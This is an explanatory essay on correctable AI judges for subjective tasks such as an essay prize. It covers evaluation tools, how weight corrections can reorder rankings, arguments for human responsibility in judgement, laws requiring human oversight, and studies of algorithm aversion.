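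Users who can't state their criteria could start from criteria the system drafts. Attune, a tool built by Chopra and colleagues, compares texts in pairs, turns the results into scores, and then derives criteria and rules that describe those scores. The user can then edit the criteria and rules instead of writing them from scratch. However, the first draft reflects the model's standard, and the eight experts who tested Attune were quick to trust criteria produced this way.

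The system then scores each essay and gives reasons. In EvalAssist, the tool behind the IBM study, the model first writes an assessment, which the software uses to select a rating from the user's scale. The user sees a summary of the assessment as the explanation. The software also repeats the judgement with the options in a different order and flags any change in the result. Because the assessment is written first, it can influence the rating, but this doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one.

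The chair can't check every essay, so the system has to pick out the uncertain ones for her. Useful signs of uncertainty include two nearly equal totals, a verdict that changes with the order of presentation, and a simulated jury that splits. Agreement between several models is weak evidence that a verdict can safely go unchecked, because models can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Sending her a few confident verdicts at random would also be sensible, since she would otherwise never see the confident mistakes.

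A chair who edits a criterion needs evidence that the edit had an effect, because the system may not apply it reliably. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations, each with an answer from an AI model and a criterion for judging it. They reversed the meaning of the criterion and changed nothing else, so the verdict should have reversed every time. It reversed in 16.8% of cases when one model had written the answers and in 32.2% when another had. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and another small model had written the reversed criteria, so a current judge with better-worded criteria would probably do much better. But Posner and Saran had similar trouble when they told GPT-4o to consider sympathy.

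With a preview, the software re-scores all the entries before a change takes effect and shows which ones would move. Chopra and colleagues first gave their 12 participants a simpler tool that rewrote the instructions after each request and re-scored everything without a preview. One participant who wanted a local change found that the model had re-scored everything, and another who expected a broad effect found that few candidates had moved. An EvalGen user had also asked to see how an edit would change the results for a whole batch of outputs.

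Finally, the system records each criterion's wording before and after a change, who changed it and why, and which essays the change affected. The chair can then undo a mistake, and the foundation can show that it judged all entrants by the same version. Attune also lets the user store cases with the scores she thinks are correct, and reports after each change how closely the system matches them. There may be no other way to measure progress on a subjective task, and one participant who was screening résumés could not track progress without such a set.

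### What a correction can change

The chair can intervene at four points, and the effects spread further at some than at others.

| What she corrects | Example | What changes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict | She names a different winner | This result only | The system repeats the mistake on the next entry |
| A reason | The "muddled" section is a deliberate dialogue | One essay's score for clarity | The verdict may not have depended on the reason |
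| A criterion | Originality includes a new use of old evidence | Every essay's score for originality | The model may misread or ignore the new wording |
| A weight | Originality should count for more than clarity | Every essay's total | Essays she wasn't thinking about may change places |

A corrected verdict is quick to give but provides little information about what the system got wrong. If the chair prefers the essay that the system ranked second, she may think the system misread one of the essays, defined originality badly or gave clarity too much weight. EvalGen had this problem with its good and bad marks. It treated an output marked good as satisfying every criterion, and several participants asked to mark each criterion separately instead.

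A corrected reason is more informative, and software can sometimes build a criterion from it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) started with experts' margin comments on documents and repeatedly refined a rubric to fit them. The refined rubrics covered more of an expert rubric's content, but in some fields they also included criteria that didn't belong. Overall agreement improved in four of the six fields. A comment on one essay may not apply to the others, so the chair should approve any general rule the software draws from it.

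Changing a criterion or a weight affects every entrant, including those whose essays the chair hasn't read. Changing a weight is more reliable, because ordinary software can apply it exactly, whereas the model has to interpret a new criterion and may misread it. But a new weight only changes how the model's existing scores are combined. If the model scored originality badly, giving originality more weight makes the ranking worse.

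### What the IBM users changed

The IBM study shows which of these corrections people make when they have the choice. Ashktorab and colleagues gave their 15 participants three tasks: judging summaries of a news article, judging the inclusiveness of the party emails, and judging whether a staff helpdesk chatbot's answers were faithful to a source document. Each participant did each task using both direct assessment, which rates each text separately on a scale the participant had defined, and pairwise assessment, which ranks the texts by comparing them in pairs.

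Participants ran the judge about 0.7 more times per task under direct assessment than under pairwise comparison, and rated its explanations about 0.7 points more helpful on a five-point scale. The difference in helpfulness may come more from the interface than from the method, because users of the pairwise version had to click on a result and read several explanations to understand a ranking. Trust in the judge did not differ significantly between the two methods.

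Seven participants preferred direct assessment, mostly because it felt clearer and gave them more control. One pointed out that the top-ranked answer can still be bad. Four preferred pairwise assessment, which spared them from defining a scale for something as vague as a good summary. The other four wanted both or said it depended on the task. *EvalAssist* (2025), a later paper on the tool, reports that users preferred direct assessment for structured tasks and pairwise comparison for subjective ones. A foundation could use pairwise comparison to choose between finalists and direct assessment to check that the winner deserves a prize.

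The 2024 paper concludes that people and the judge agreed more closely under direct assessment, but its results section doesn't support this. The only difference in agreement that section reports is between tasks, and it isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

Participants made many kinds of changes. They made criteria more specific or more general, added or removed points on a scale, listed things the judge should exclude, and gave it extra instructions. Some switched to a different judge model. Others changed the answer they had expected after reading the judge's explanation, and one said the judge had applied his own criterion more accurately than he had. He may well be right, but when people change their answers to match the judge's, agreement can rise either because they were persuaded or because they gave in.

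Participants also tended to make their criteria too narrow. They kept adjusting the wording until the judge handled one article's summaries correctly, but the resulting criteria would not work for another article. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users a varied sample while they edit. The same problem arises with weights, and there its size is easy to calculate.

### One correction, worked through

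Suppose next year's prize has three new finalists, A, B and C, and the system scores each from 0 to 10 for originality and clarity. The total is:

score = w₁ × originality + w₂ × clarity

Both weights start at 0.5, which gives essay B a total of 6.5, A 6.0 and C 5.5. The logistic model of choice introduced earlier, without its constant, turns the gap between two totals into the probability that one essay is preferred to the other. For A over B, that probability is σ(6.0 − 6.5) = σ(−0.5), or about 0.38.

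The chair reads A and B and prefers A. The software now adjusts the weights to make her choice more probable, using a standard method called a gradient step:

new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − p) × (A's scores − B's scores)

Here p is the 0.38 that the model gave to her choice. The less probable her choice was, the larger the adjustment. A beats B by 3 points on originality and loses by 4 on clarity, so with a step size of 0.1:

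w₁ = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.62 × 3 ≈ 0.69

w₂ = 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.62 × 4 ≈ 0.25

The table gives the new totals, calculated before rounding the weights, and the totals for a step half as large.

| Essay | Originality | Clarity | Original total | After a step of 0.1 | After a step of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.25 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.50 | 5.44 | 5.97 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 5.50 | 6.68 | 6.09 |

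With the step of 0.1, the correction puts A ahead of B, as the chair asked, but it also moves C from last place to first. She never compared C with anything, and C scored only 2 for clarity. Without a preview, she might announce a winner that she would have rejected after reading its first page.

The software inferred too much from her choice of A over B. A beats B whenever originality counts for more than 4/3 as much as clarity, but C beats A only when originality counts for more than twice as much. Her choice supports only the first condition, yet the step of 0.1 raised the ratio to about 2.7, enough for C to beat A. A step of 0.05 raises it to about 1.6, and A wins. The prize therefore depends on the step size, a technical setting that a developer probably chose and the chair has never heard of.

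A preview turns this into a question she can answer. The software shows that C would win and asks whether she prefers C to A. If she says no, the ratio should lie between 4/3 and 2, which puts A first. If she reads C and finds she prefers it, she has learned something about her own standard, as the EvalGen users did about theirs.

The preview may also show her that she corrected the wrong thing. Suppose she preferred A because the system had scored its clarity too harshly, and it deserved a 6. Correcting that score and keeping the original weights would raise A's total to 7.0, enough to win, without changing the totals for B and C. Or she may believe that no essay as unclear as C should win, however original it is. A fixed rule would express that better than a weight, because with weights, enough originality can always make up for a lack of clarity. One of Chopra and colleagues' participants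 wanted such a rule, under which no essay shorter than 5,000 characters could score above 5.

### Effort, delay and unequal standards

Corrections take work. EvalGen's marking screen had a button labelled "I'm Tired", and although more than half of the participants were interested in revising their checks further, only three went back to the start to do it. Even after this effort, participants' ratings of whether the final checks matched their marks ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate such a system without marking every output, which would defeat its purpose.

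Each correction can also delay the result. If the foundation compares its finalists in pairs, rewording a criterion means running every comparison again. This may take the machine only minutes, but the chair then has to review what changed and may find something else to correct. If criteria never fully settle, the foundation has to set a deadline for changes.

Corrections can subject entrants to different standards, and this is the drawback that matters most to them. If the chair redefines originality after twenty essays and the system scores only the remaining twenty by the new definition, an entrant's result depends on when her essay was scored. If the chair overrules individual verdicts, she helps only the entrants whose essays she happened to open. And if each committee member corrects a personal copy of the system, the copies' scores will come to differ as the members' own judgements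 do, which would restore the variation between judges that an autonomous judge removes.

A shared set of criteria and a complete re-scoring after every change would solve most of this. But raising the weight on originality after the deadline would still be unfair to an entrant who saw clarity listed first in the announcement and spent her last week making her middle section clearer, even if the new weight applied to everyone. The foundation could let the chair clarify the announced criteria during the judging but save any change of weight for the following year. It could also publish the weights in advance so that entrants could hold it to them, though some might then write for the formula.

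## The case for leaving the decision to a person

A foundation that uses software to judge an essay contest could publish its weights and re-score every entry after each change, and an entrant might still ask which person decided that her essay should lose. More accurate software would not satisfy her if she believes that some judgements have to come from a person.

Many common objections to AI judges are only about what machines can do, so they would no longer hold if machines became good enough. Paar (2026), for example, argues that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to give reasoned justifications. Paar considers these to be differences in kind that better systems would not remove, but they are still claims about what machines can do.

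*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes the Better Decision Argument. According to this argument, the principles that seem to support a right to a human decision support only a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Suppose a machine always picked the essay in a contest that the best possible committee would pick. The argument implies that an entrant would lose nothing if the machine decided alone. Anyone who disagrees has to name something the entrant would still lose.

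### Someone has to answer for the verdict

One possible reason to leave the decision to a person is that a person can answer for the result. If the system wrongly disqualified an entrant, the foundation could apologise and compensate her, much as the owner of a faulty lift compensates an injured passenger. But the foundation's director might know only that the system did well in tests. The director could defend installing it, but could not defend the decision that this essay should lose, having never made it. According to the responsibility argument, the entrant is owed someone who judged her essay, stands by the reasons and can be questioned about them.

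Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that people should not delegate judging to AI, even if the system can print reasons for its verdicts, because a normative rationale would be missing. One interpretation is that a printed reason justifies a verdict only if somebody accepted it as a reason. Some senior judges take a similar view of their own work. In interviews reported by Village Magazine, judges of the UK Supreme Court said moral responsibility is one of the things that separate legal judgement from logic. One insisted that nobody else would write any part of a judgment that he or she handed down. Assistants may analyse the cases, but the judge then goes back and reads them.

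The best reply is that human judges avoid responsibility too. Clerks draft many US Supreme Court opinions, though the justices still answer for them. Juries in English and American criminal trials convict people without giving reasons. Judges generally cannot be sued over their rulings. The legal historian James Whitman traces the reasonable-doubt standard to medieval Christian jurors, who feared making a judgement they thought belonged to God. He suggests that the unanimity rule gave jurors "moral comfort" by spreading responsibility among the twelve of them. A secret ballot gives members of a prize committee the same comfort.

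These examples show that people often fall short of the standard, but that doesn't make it a bad standard. A committee member can at least be made to explain her verdict, and she may be ashamed of a careless one. But the examples also show that putting a human name on the result isn't enough. An entrant can do more with a machine's detailed reasons, even if no person holds those reasons, than with a human vote that comes without any. The responsibility argument therefore supports having a person who gives reasons and answers questions, and many human judges do neither.

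### Feeling the weight of the outcome

In *Mercy*, a film released in January 2026, an AI judge gives a man accused of murder 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues that a verdict reached this way rests on a misunderstanding of what judging guilt involves. Jurors imagine being in the defendant's position, think about what the crime and the verdict will do to other people, and worry about hurting someone innocent. She thinks this unease is an essential part of the judgement, and that a procedure that removed it would not be an improvement.

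Chakravarti also distinguishes the quantity of a juror's uncertainty from its quality. Two jurors might each be 90% sure of a defendant's guilt but have different kinds of doubt, which the figure doesn't show. One suspects that a witness misremembered the time, which the jury could usefully discuss. The other is troubled that the police never investigated an obvious suspect, and discussion can't supply the missing evidence. Chakravarti draws here on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. As she presents him, Smith accepts that AI can make powerful calculations but thinks that judgement requires people to deliberate about how their ethical ideals apply to particular conditions, and to grapple with what others think is at stake.

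Her argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that feeling the weight of a verdict makes jurors more careful. That may be true, but feelings can also mislead, as they possibly did when a sympathetic defendant swayed the federal judges in Posner and Saran's experiment. Developers could also build a system that reports conflicting evidence separately from missing evidence. The second claim is that a community should not punish anyone unless some of its members have faced up to what they are doing to that person. Greater accuracy doesn't answer this moral claim, but the claim is hard to prove to someone who doesn't share it. It is also hard to enforce, since a court can give twelve people the chance to feel the gravity of a conviction but can't make them feel it.

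However, some people may get no hearing at all if a person must decide every case. Buckland, a former British justice minister, points out that the Crown Courts of England and Wales ended 2022 with more than 60,000 outstanding cases, and that AI could make justice accessible to people who can't afford lawyers. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, a blog post by rawveg (2026), reports that India's backlog is above 56 million cases. A tenant trying to recover a deposit might reasonably prefer a machine's ruling this week to waiting three years for a judge's full attention.

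The reply works well for the tenant but less well for the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes, where the moral-weight argument is strongest. It also depends on the assumption that the shortage of judges is fixed. A government could hire more, and cheap machine hearings might reduce the pressure to do so, until only people with money got a human judge. Neither side of this dispute matters much for the essay prize, because losing a prize is disappointing but isn't a punishment, and a committee with forty entries can read them all.

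### Values that judges settle while deciding

A third argument concerns what judges do when the existing standards run out. On his legal theory blog, Solum (2026), in *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming and William Lehr of MIT. They argue that judgement can't be reduced to computation when the rules rest on values that people are still contesting and renegotiating. They identify three classes of case in which this happens, each of which could come up in an essay prize:

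- In cases of novelty, social or technological change produces facts that nobody designed the rules for. The foundation has always required an entrant's "own work", and this year someone has worked out an argument aloud and had a language model write the sentences.
- In cases of imprecision, the facts are settled but the standard doesn't determine on which side of the line they fall. The committee agrees about what an essay on beekeeping argues, but not about whether beekeeping is a public question.
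- In cases of incommensurability, the judge has to weigh interests that have no common measure. One finalist has written the better essay, and another has brought to light an injustice that nobody else had written about.

Alston and Lehr argue that an algorithm can weigh evidence only after somebody has chosen the values to weigh it against, and that in a hard case choosing those values is the judge's job. In the earlier worked example, equal weights on originality and clarity put essay B ahead of essay A, so whoever chose the weights had in effect chosen between the essays before reading either. Alston and Lehr conclude that AI moves the political choice in judging from the judge to the people who design and govern the system, rather than removing it.

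They say their argument holds however capable AI becomes. That seems too strong if it means a machine can't respond to a new situation. Given the dictated essay, a current language model could write a sensible discussion of what "own work" should now mean, and a human judge also comes to the case with values formed earlier. The argument is more convincing as a point about authority. A model might propose the same new meaning as the committee, but the foundation has given only the committee the power to decide what its rules will mean, and it can replace members who decide badly.

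If the problem is that an AI system lacks authority, however, the parties could grant it by consent. Two companies could agree in their contract that a named model with published instructions will settle any dispute about the quality of the goods. They might even prefer values fixed in advance, because they could then predict the result. People who enter for a prize likewise accept its rules.

Consent is a good answer when the verdict binds only people who could have refused. An employee who must accept automated discipline to get a job has much less choice, and a court's ruling on a novel question also governs people who were never asked. Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI adjudication will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, to "codified justice". If they are right, people may consent to machine judges partly because living with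 such systems has changed what they expect of a judge.

Some legislators have taken this choice away from the parties. California's SB 574, signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). Before the bill passed, Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* predicted that it would make the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator virtually unusable in the state, even though a human arbitrator signs each award.

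### Which arguments also exclude a correctable judge

Critics often direct these arguments at AI that fully replaces the human decision-maker. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) discusses AI that replaces appellate judges rather than AI that assists them, because this brings out the values at stake more forcefully. All three arguments count against an autonomous judge, although the argument from contested values applies only in hard cases. Alston and Lehr are happy for AI to help with routine matters and to act as a check on bias and noise. The three arguments lead to different conclusions about the correctable judge.

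The responsibility argument allows the chair of an essay prize to use a system, provided that she can defend the verdict as her own. She can if she read the finalists, examined the system's criteria and reasons, and was prepared to change them. An arrangement in which the system's choice goes out on Friday unless she intervenes is more doubtful. She can answer for the result if she considered the essays and decided not to intervene, but nobody can if she was too busy to consider them.

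A correctable judge fits the argument from contested values fairly well, because a chair who revises a criterion after reading an unexpected essay is doing the renegotiating that Alston and Lehr describe. But the chair can do this only if someone notices that the case is hard. If the system scored the dictated essay like any other fluent entry and didn't flag it, the chair might never learn that "own work" needed rethinking.

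Of the reasons for leaving a decision to a person, its moral weight rules out the most uses of AI. A juror who opens the file and finds a guilt score of 97.5% already has an answer, and she may end up asking whether the number is reliable when she should be asking whether to convict. Chakravarti compares getting information from AI to a salve for difficult decisions, and thinks it is the wrong kind of answer to whether the state should punish someone. She accepts AI for research, for finding patterns in large amounts of evidence and for administration. She would presumably reject a system that proposed a verdict, even if the jurors could correct every one of its criteria.

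### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly avoided choosing between these arguments. Their rules impose three easily confused kinds of requirement: that a person make the decision, that a person review a system's output, or that the person the decision is about be able to contest the result.

| Rule | Human decision | Human review | Right to contest | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must play a real part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes, under the same two exceptions | May 2018 |
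| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Oversight must be possible | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 947 | No, but an employer may not rely solely on a system | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on a system | No | July 2027 |
| India, draft court regulations | Yes | Yes | A new national body would hear complaints about AI use | Draft of June 2026 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused mortgage would qualify, but a small essay prize probably would not. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit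 consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's data protection regulators endorsed guidelines in 2018 under which human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision exercises meaningful oversight. This is stricter than the article's bare wording, which Baum and Laux thought a perfunctory approval might satisfy. The Court went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused, and it argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take a decision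 outside Article 22 if the score has already determined the outcome.

In a second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court considered the case of a customer whose application for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract was refused after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The ruling rests on Article 15, which covers access to information, but the Court linked it to Article 22 because a person can't effectively contest a decision she doesn't understand.

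Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems and gives no rights to the person being judged. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require a person to approve each verdict, although two people must normally confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. A correctable judge with a person on the loop could therefore comply. The high-risk list includes systems that mark students' work and systems that help courts interpret and apply the law, but a foundation's public essay prize probably falls outside it. One of the Act's recitals states that final decisions in court must remain a human-driven activity, though recitals only guide interpretation. An amending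 law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that labour unions sponsored the bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires an employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output to have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

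The corroboration may be weak. The reviewer can use personnel files or interviews, but the law also lets her use the same data that produced the output, so a manager could confirm a low productivity score by looking at the log from which the software calculated it. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law also doesn't define "primarily relies". Employers have some reason to be careful, because once someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Dismissed workers are entitled to a notice, a person to contact and, on request, a description of their own data that the system used, but not to a second decision. They also can't sue under the act themselves, because it leaves enforcement to the labor commissioner and public prosecutors,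 according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

India's proposal comes closest to the position that a person must decide. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) are a draft, which the court published for comment in June, and have no legal force until the chief justices bring them into effect. They would make a human judge "the determinative authority in all adjudicative decisions", without exception. Judges could treat a system's output on guilt, liability or sentence only as advice and would have to evaluate it independently. Courts could not use AI at all to score a defendant's risk of reoffending or a witness's credibility. The draft does, however, include a presumption in favour of adopting AI for work such as transcription, translation and legal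 research.

The draft also puts the responsibility argument into legal form. An officer who decides with AI's help would be solely accountable for the decision, and could not excuse a plainly wrong one by pointing to a fabricated citation or an opaque system. Officers would have to take reasonable care to verify an AI output before using it, but the draft leaves a gap because the officer accountable for the tool could waive this check by recording reasons in writing.

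## Do people trust a machine less when the judgement is subjective?

Even where the law would allow a foundation to let a system judge its prize, entrants might refuse to accept the result. Researchers have asked people how much they trust a machine, observed whether people choose it over a person and, much less often, studied how people react to a decision that goes against them. The same person can respond differently on each measure. An entrant might say in a survey that she trusts a committee more, enter the machine-judged prize because it pays sooner, and then demand that a person reread her essay when she loses.

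### Dating advice and share prices

The best-known evidence that subjectivity matters comes from *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019). It asked people how much they would trust either a human expert or an algorithm with 26 tasks, from piloting a plane and predicting heart disease to recommending music and romantic partners. People trusted the human more on 77% of the tasks, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), which later put the same questions to language models. People thought algorithms were better than experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring staff and matchmaking.

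Because people can give trust ratings without acting on them, Castelo and colleagues also ran four Facebook ads offering dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their own summary of the research, reports that about 2.1% of viewers clicked on the human dating adviser and 0.5% on the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. The two advertising experiments supplied nearly all of the project's roughly 56,000 participants. A click may show curiosity as much as trust, but people clicked without knowing they were in a study.

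Castelo and colleagues called a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests on opinion or intuition. They found that they could change how people saw a task. Boston University's summary of their paper, also titled *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), describes a second pair of ads for algorithmic dating advice. The ad that called objective data the best way to choose a date drew more clicks than the neutral one.

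Another experiment used a forecast of a stock index, which has a correct answer however it is described. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm's forecast measured 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Other participants first read about algorithms that make art and music and recognise emotions. For them, the corresponding figures were 0.40 and 0.36, and the effect of the description disappeared.

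This fits Castelo and colleagues' preferred explanation, that people doubt a machine's ability to do work that they do by intuition or feeling. Evidence that an algorithm did better than a person didn't fully remove this doubt, and people were less willing to believe the evidence when the task seemed subjective.

### Decisions about workers and patients

Most of these people were choosing help for themselves, so their position was closer to the committee chair's than to an entrant's. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, looked at decisions about other people. In September 2016, 228 Americans each read a short scenario in which a manager or an algorithm made a decision about a worker, then rated the decision from 1 to 7. Lee classed two of the decisions as needing mechanical skills (assigning maintenance checks in a factory and scheduling shifts in a café) and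 two as needing human skills (picking job applicants for interview and evaluating call-centre staff from the content and tone of their calls).

| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Picking applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
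| Evaluating staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The gaps in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and those in the last two are large. Lee expected participants to see the algorithm as fairer at hiring and evaluation because it is free of favouritism, but found the opposite. A few participants did call it unbiased, but most thought it would miss qualities that can't be quantified. One said of the applicant, "He could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases." Participants gave managers more benefit of the doubt, assuming that someone who held the post had the skill for it. Few mentioned bias or tiredness, the human weaknesses that the case for an autonomous judge rests on.

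Lee's experiment used only four scenarios, so it can't show that subjectivity caused the gaps. Hiring and appraisal also matter more to a worker than a maintenance rota does, and Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms less when more is at stake.

The moral content of a decision seems to have its own effect on trust. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels asked 706 people how likely they would be to change health insurer if an algorithm took over one of seven decisions the insurer makes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.8 for choosing who receives advertisements and 3.4 for deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine. Across the seven decisions, the intention to leave correlated closely with how strongly people felt that the decision involved right and wrong.

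Dietvorst and Bartels think people object to algorithms because they expect them to maximise some measured outcome and ignore everything else. If so, people should also object to a human who decides that way. In one experiment, about 1,500 people read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines to cover, and half of them also read that the company would train the employee or algorithm to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. The training raised customers' intention to leave from 2.10 to 2.66 for the employee, but only from 2.91 to 3.08 for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected the algorithm to decide that way. Intention to leave was still lower for the trained employee than for the untrained algorithm, so this expectation explains only part of the objection.

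Some of the remaining distrust doesn't seem to be about accuracy either. In two other experiments, participants were told that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate, and chose between them for six decisions, from who should get shop coupons to which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood. On a scale where 1 meant considering only the person and 7 only the algorithm, the average in the first experiment fell from 4.4 for the decision with the least moral content to 3.1 for the one with the most. This suggests that people would mind a machine less when it ranks contest essays than when it decides whether a remark was insulting.

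### Experiments that find little aversion

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people making estimates and forecasts relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who lost accuracy by ignoring the advice. These results are compatible with what Castelo and colleagues found, because estimates and forecasts mostly have answers that can be checked later.

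A Dutch study is harder to reconcile with it, because it included dating. Handing a decision to a machine usually means giving up control in exchange for a better result, so someone who refuses may dislike losing control or doubt the benefit without objecting to machines. Gabi Schaap and two colleagues at Radboud University therefore separately varied who decided, how large the benefit was and whether the user kept control, in three preregistered experiments with 1,192 people, published in 2024. People's acceptance of the decision-maker depended on the benefit and on control, but not on whether it was human. In Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them*, Schaap says that people call algorithms frightening in general debate, but that in concrete situations "the objections suddenly fall away".

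The difference may come from what participants knew. Someone who sees an ad for algorithmic dating advice has only her own idea of what an algorithm can do, while Schaap's participants had information about the benefits and so had less need to guess. Control also gives people a reason to accept a machine they think is imperfect. Earlier experiments by Dietvorst and others had found that people use such algorithms more readily if they can modify them slightly. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) then had people choose directly between algorithms and human decision-makers. They concluded that people trade control against benefits and that the balance depends on the context, a more cautious result than the first.

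Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, sets out the possible reasons in a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

aversion = k × (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H), where k = τ_q / (τ_q + τ_η)

Here μ_H and μ_A are the average quality people expect from humans and algorithms, and c_H and c_A are how much people dislike relying on each, whatever the quality. The weight k depends on how sure people are of their prior beliefs (τ_q) and how clearly they can see the quality of the work (τ_η). Suppose people expect a committee's work to deserve a 7 and a machine's a 5. If what they see is as informative as what they already believed, k is 1/2 and the gap in belief lowers the machine's rating by 1 point relative to the committee's. If what they see is nine times as informative, k is 1/10 and the gap lowers it by 0.2 points. Any dislike counts in full in both cases.

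The formula predicts more aversion when quality is hard to see, as it usually is in subjective work. In March 2025, Antoniou tested this on 349 people in Britain. Each marked five answers to multiple-choice economics questions as correct or incorrect, and earned 50p for each mark that was right. Antoniou told some participants that academic economists had given the answers, told others that AI chatbots had, and told the rest nothing about the source. The answers were the same whatever source participants were given, if any. Half the participants had questions with a mathematical solution, and the other half had questions of judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would help more people find homes within five years.

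Antoniou scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers marked incorrect from the number marked correct. The human label raised this score by 0.26 on the questions of judgement (p = 0.42) and lowered it by 0.12 on the mathematical ones. Neither difference is significant. Antoniou estimates that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small to moderate effect, so it could have missed a modest penalty for the machine. A large penalty is unlikely, because the standard error allows a human advantage of only up to about 0.9 on the questions of judgement. That is less than half an answer in five, since changing one answer from incorrect to correct moves the score by 2.

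However, the task was quite different from judging a prize. An answer to a question of judgement counted as correct if at least 70% of academic economists had agreed on it, and participants had money at stake in matching that answer. They could also read each answer themselves. Nobody asked them whether they would let a chatbot judge their own work, and Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people hand over a decision.

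### Whether newer models have changed this

If people distrust machines with subjective tasks because they think machines lack intuition and feeling, a few years of using chatbots might have changed their minds. In 2019, Castelo and colleagues had to tell participants that algorithms could make art and recognise emotions. Many people have now seen a language model write a poem or a letter of condolence.

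Whether the penalty for subjective tasks has shrunk is an open question. Researchers could test this directly by giving Castelo's 26 tasks to a new group of people and naming a current language model as the alternative to the expert, but no one seems to have published such a study. Antoniou's result is a hint that the penalty has shrunk, but the questions were about economics and the chatbots named, such as ChatGPT-3 and Google Bard, were already old. In Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary style, a label naming AI as the author still made people less likely to choose a passage. That shows a prejudice against machines as writers, though, and people might feel differently about machines as judges.

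Bo and colleagues reran the tasks with language models as the respondents. In mid-2024, all eight models they tested gave the human expert higher trust ratings, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale. When they repeated the exercise in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, the average gap had almost closed, but the models still rated human experts higher for subjective and interpretive tasks. These results can't replace a survey of people. Bo and colleagues warn that newer models may be less suitable for simulating human attitudes, and the change could come from how developers train them.

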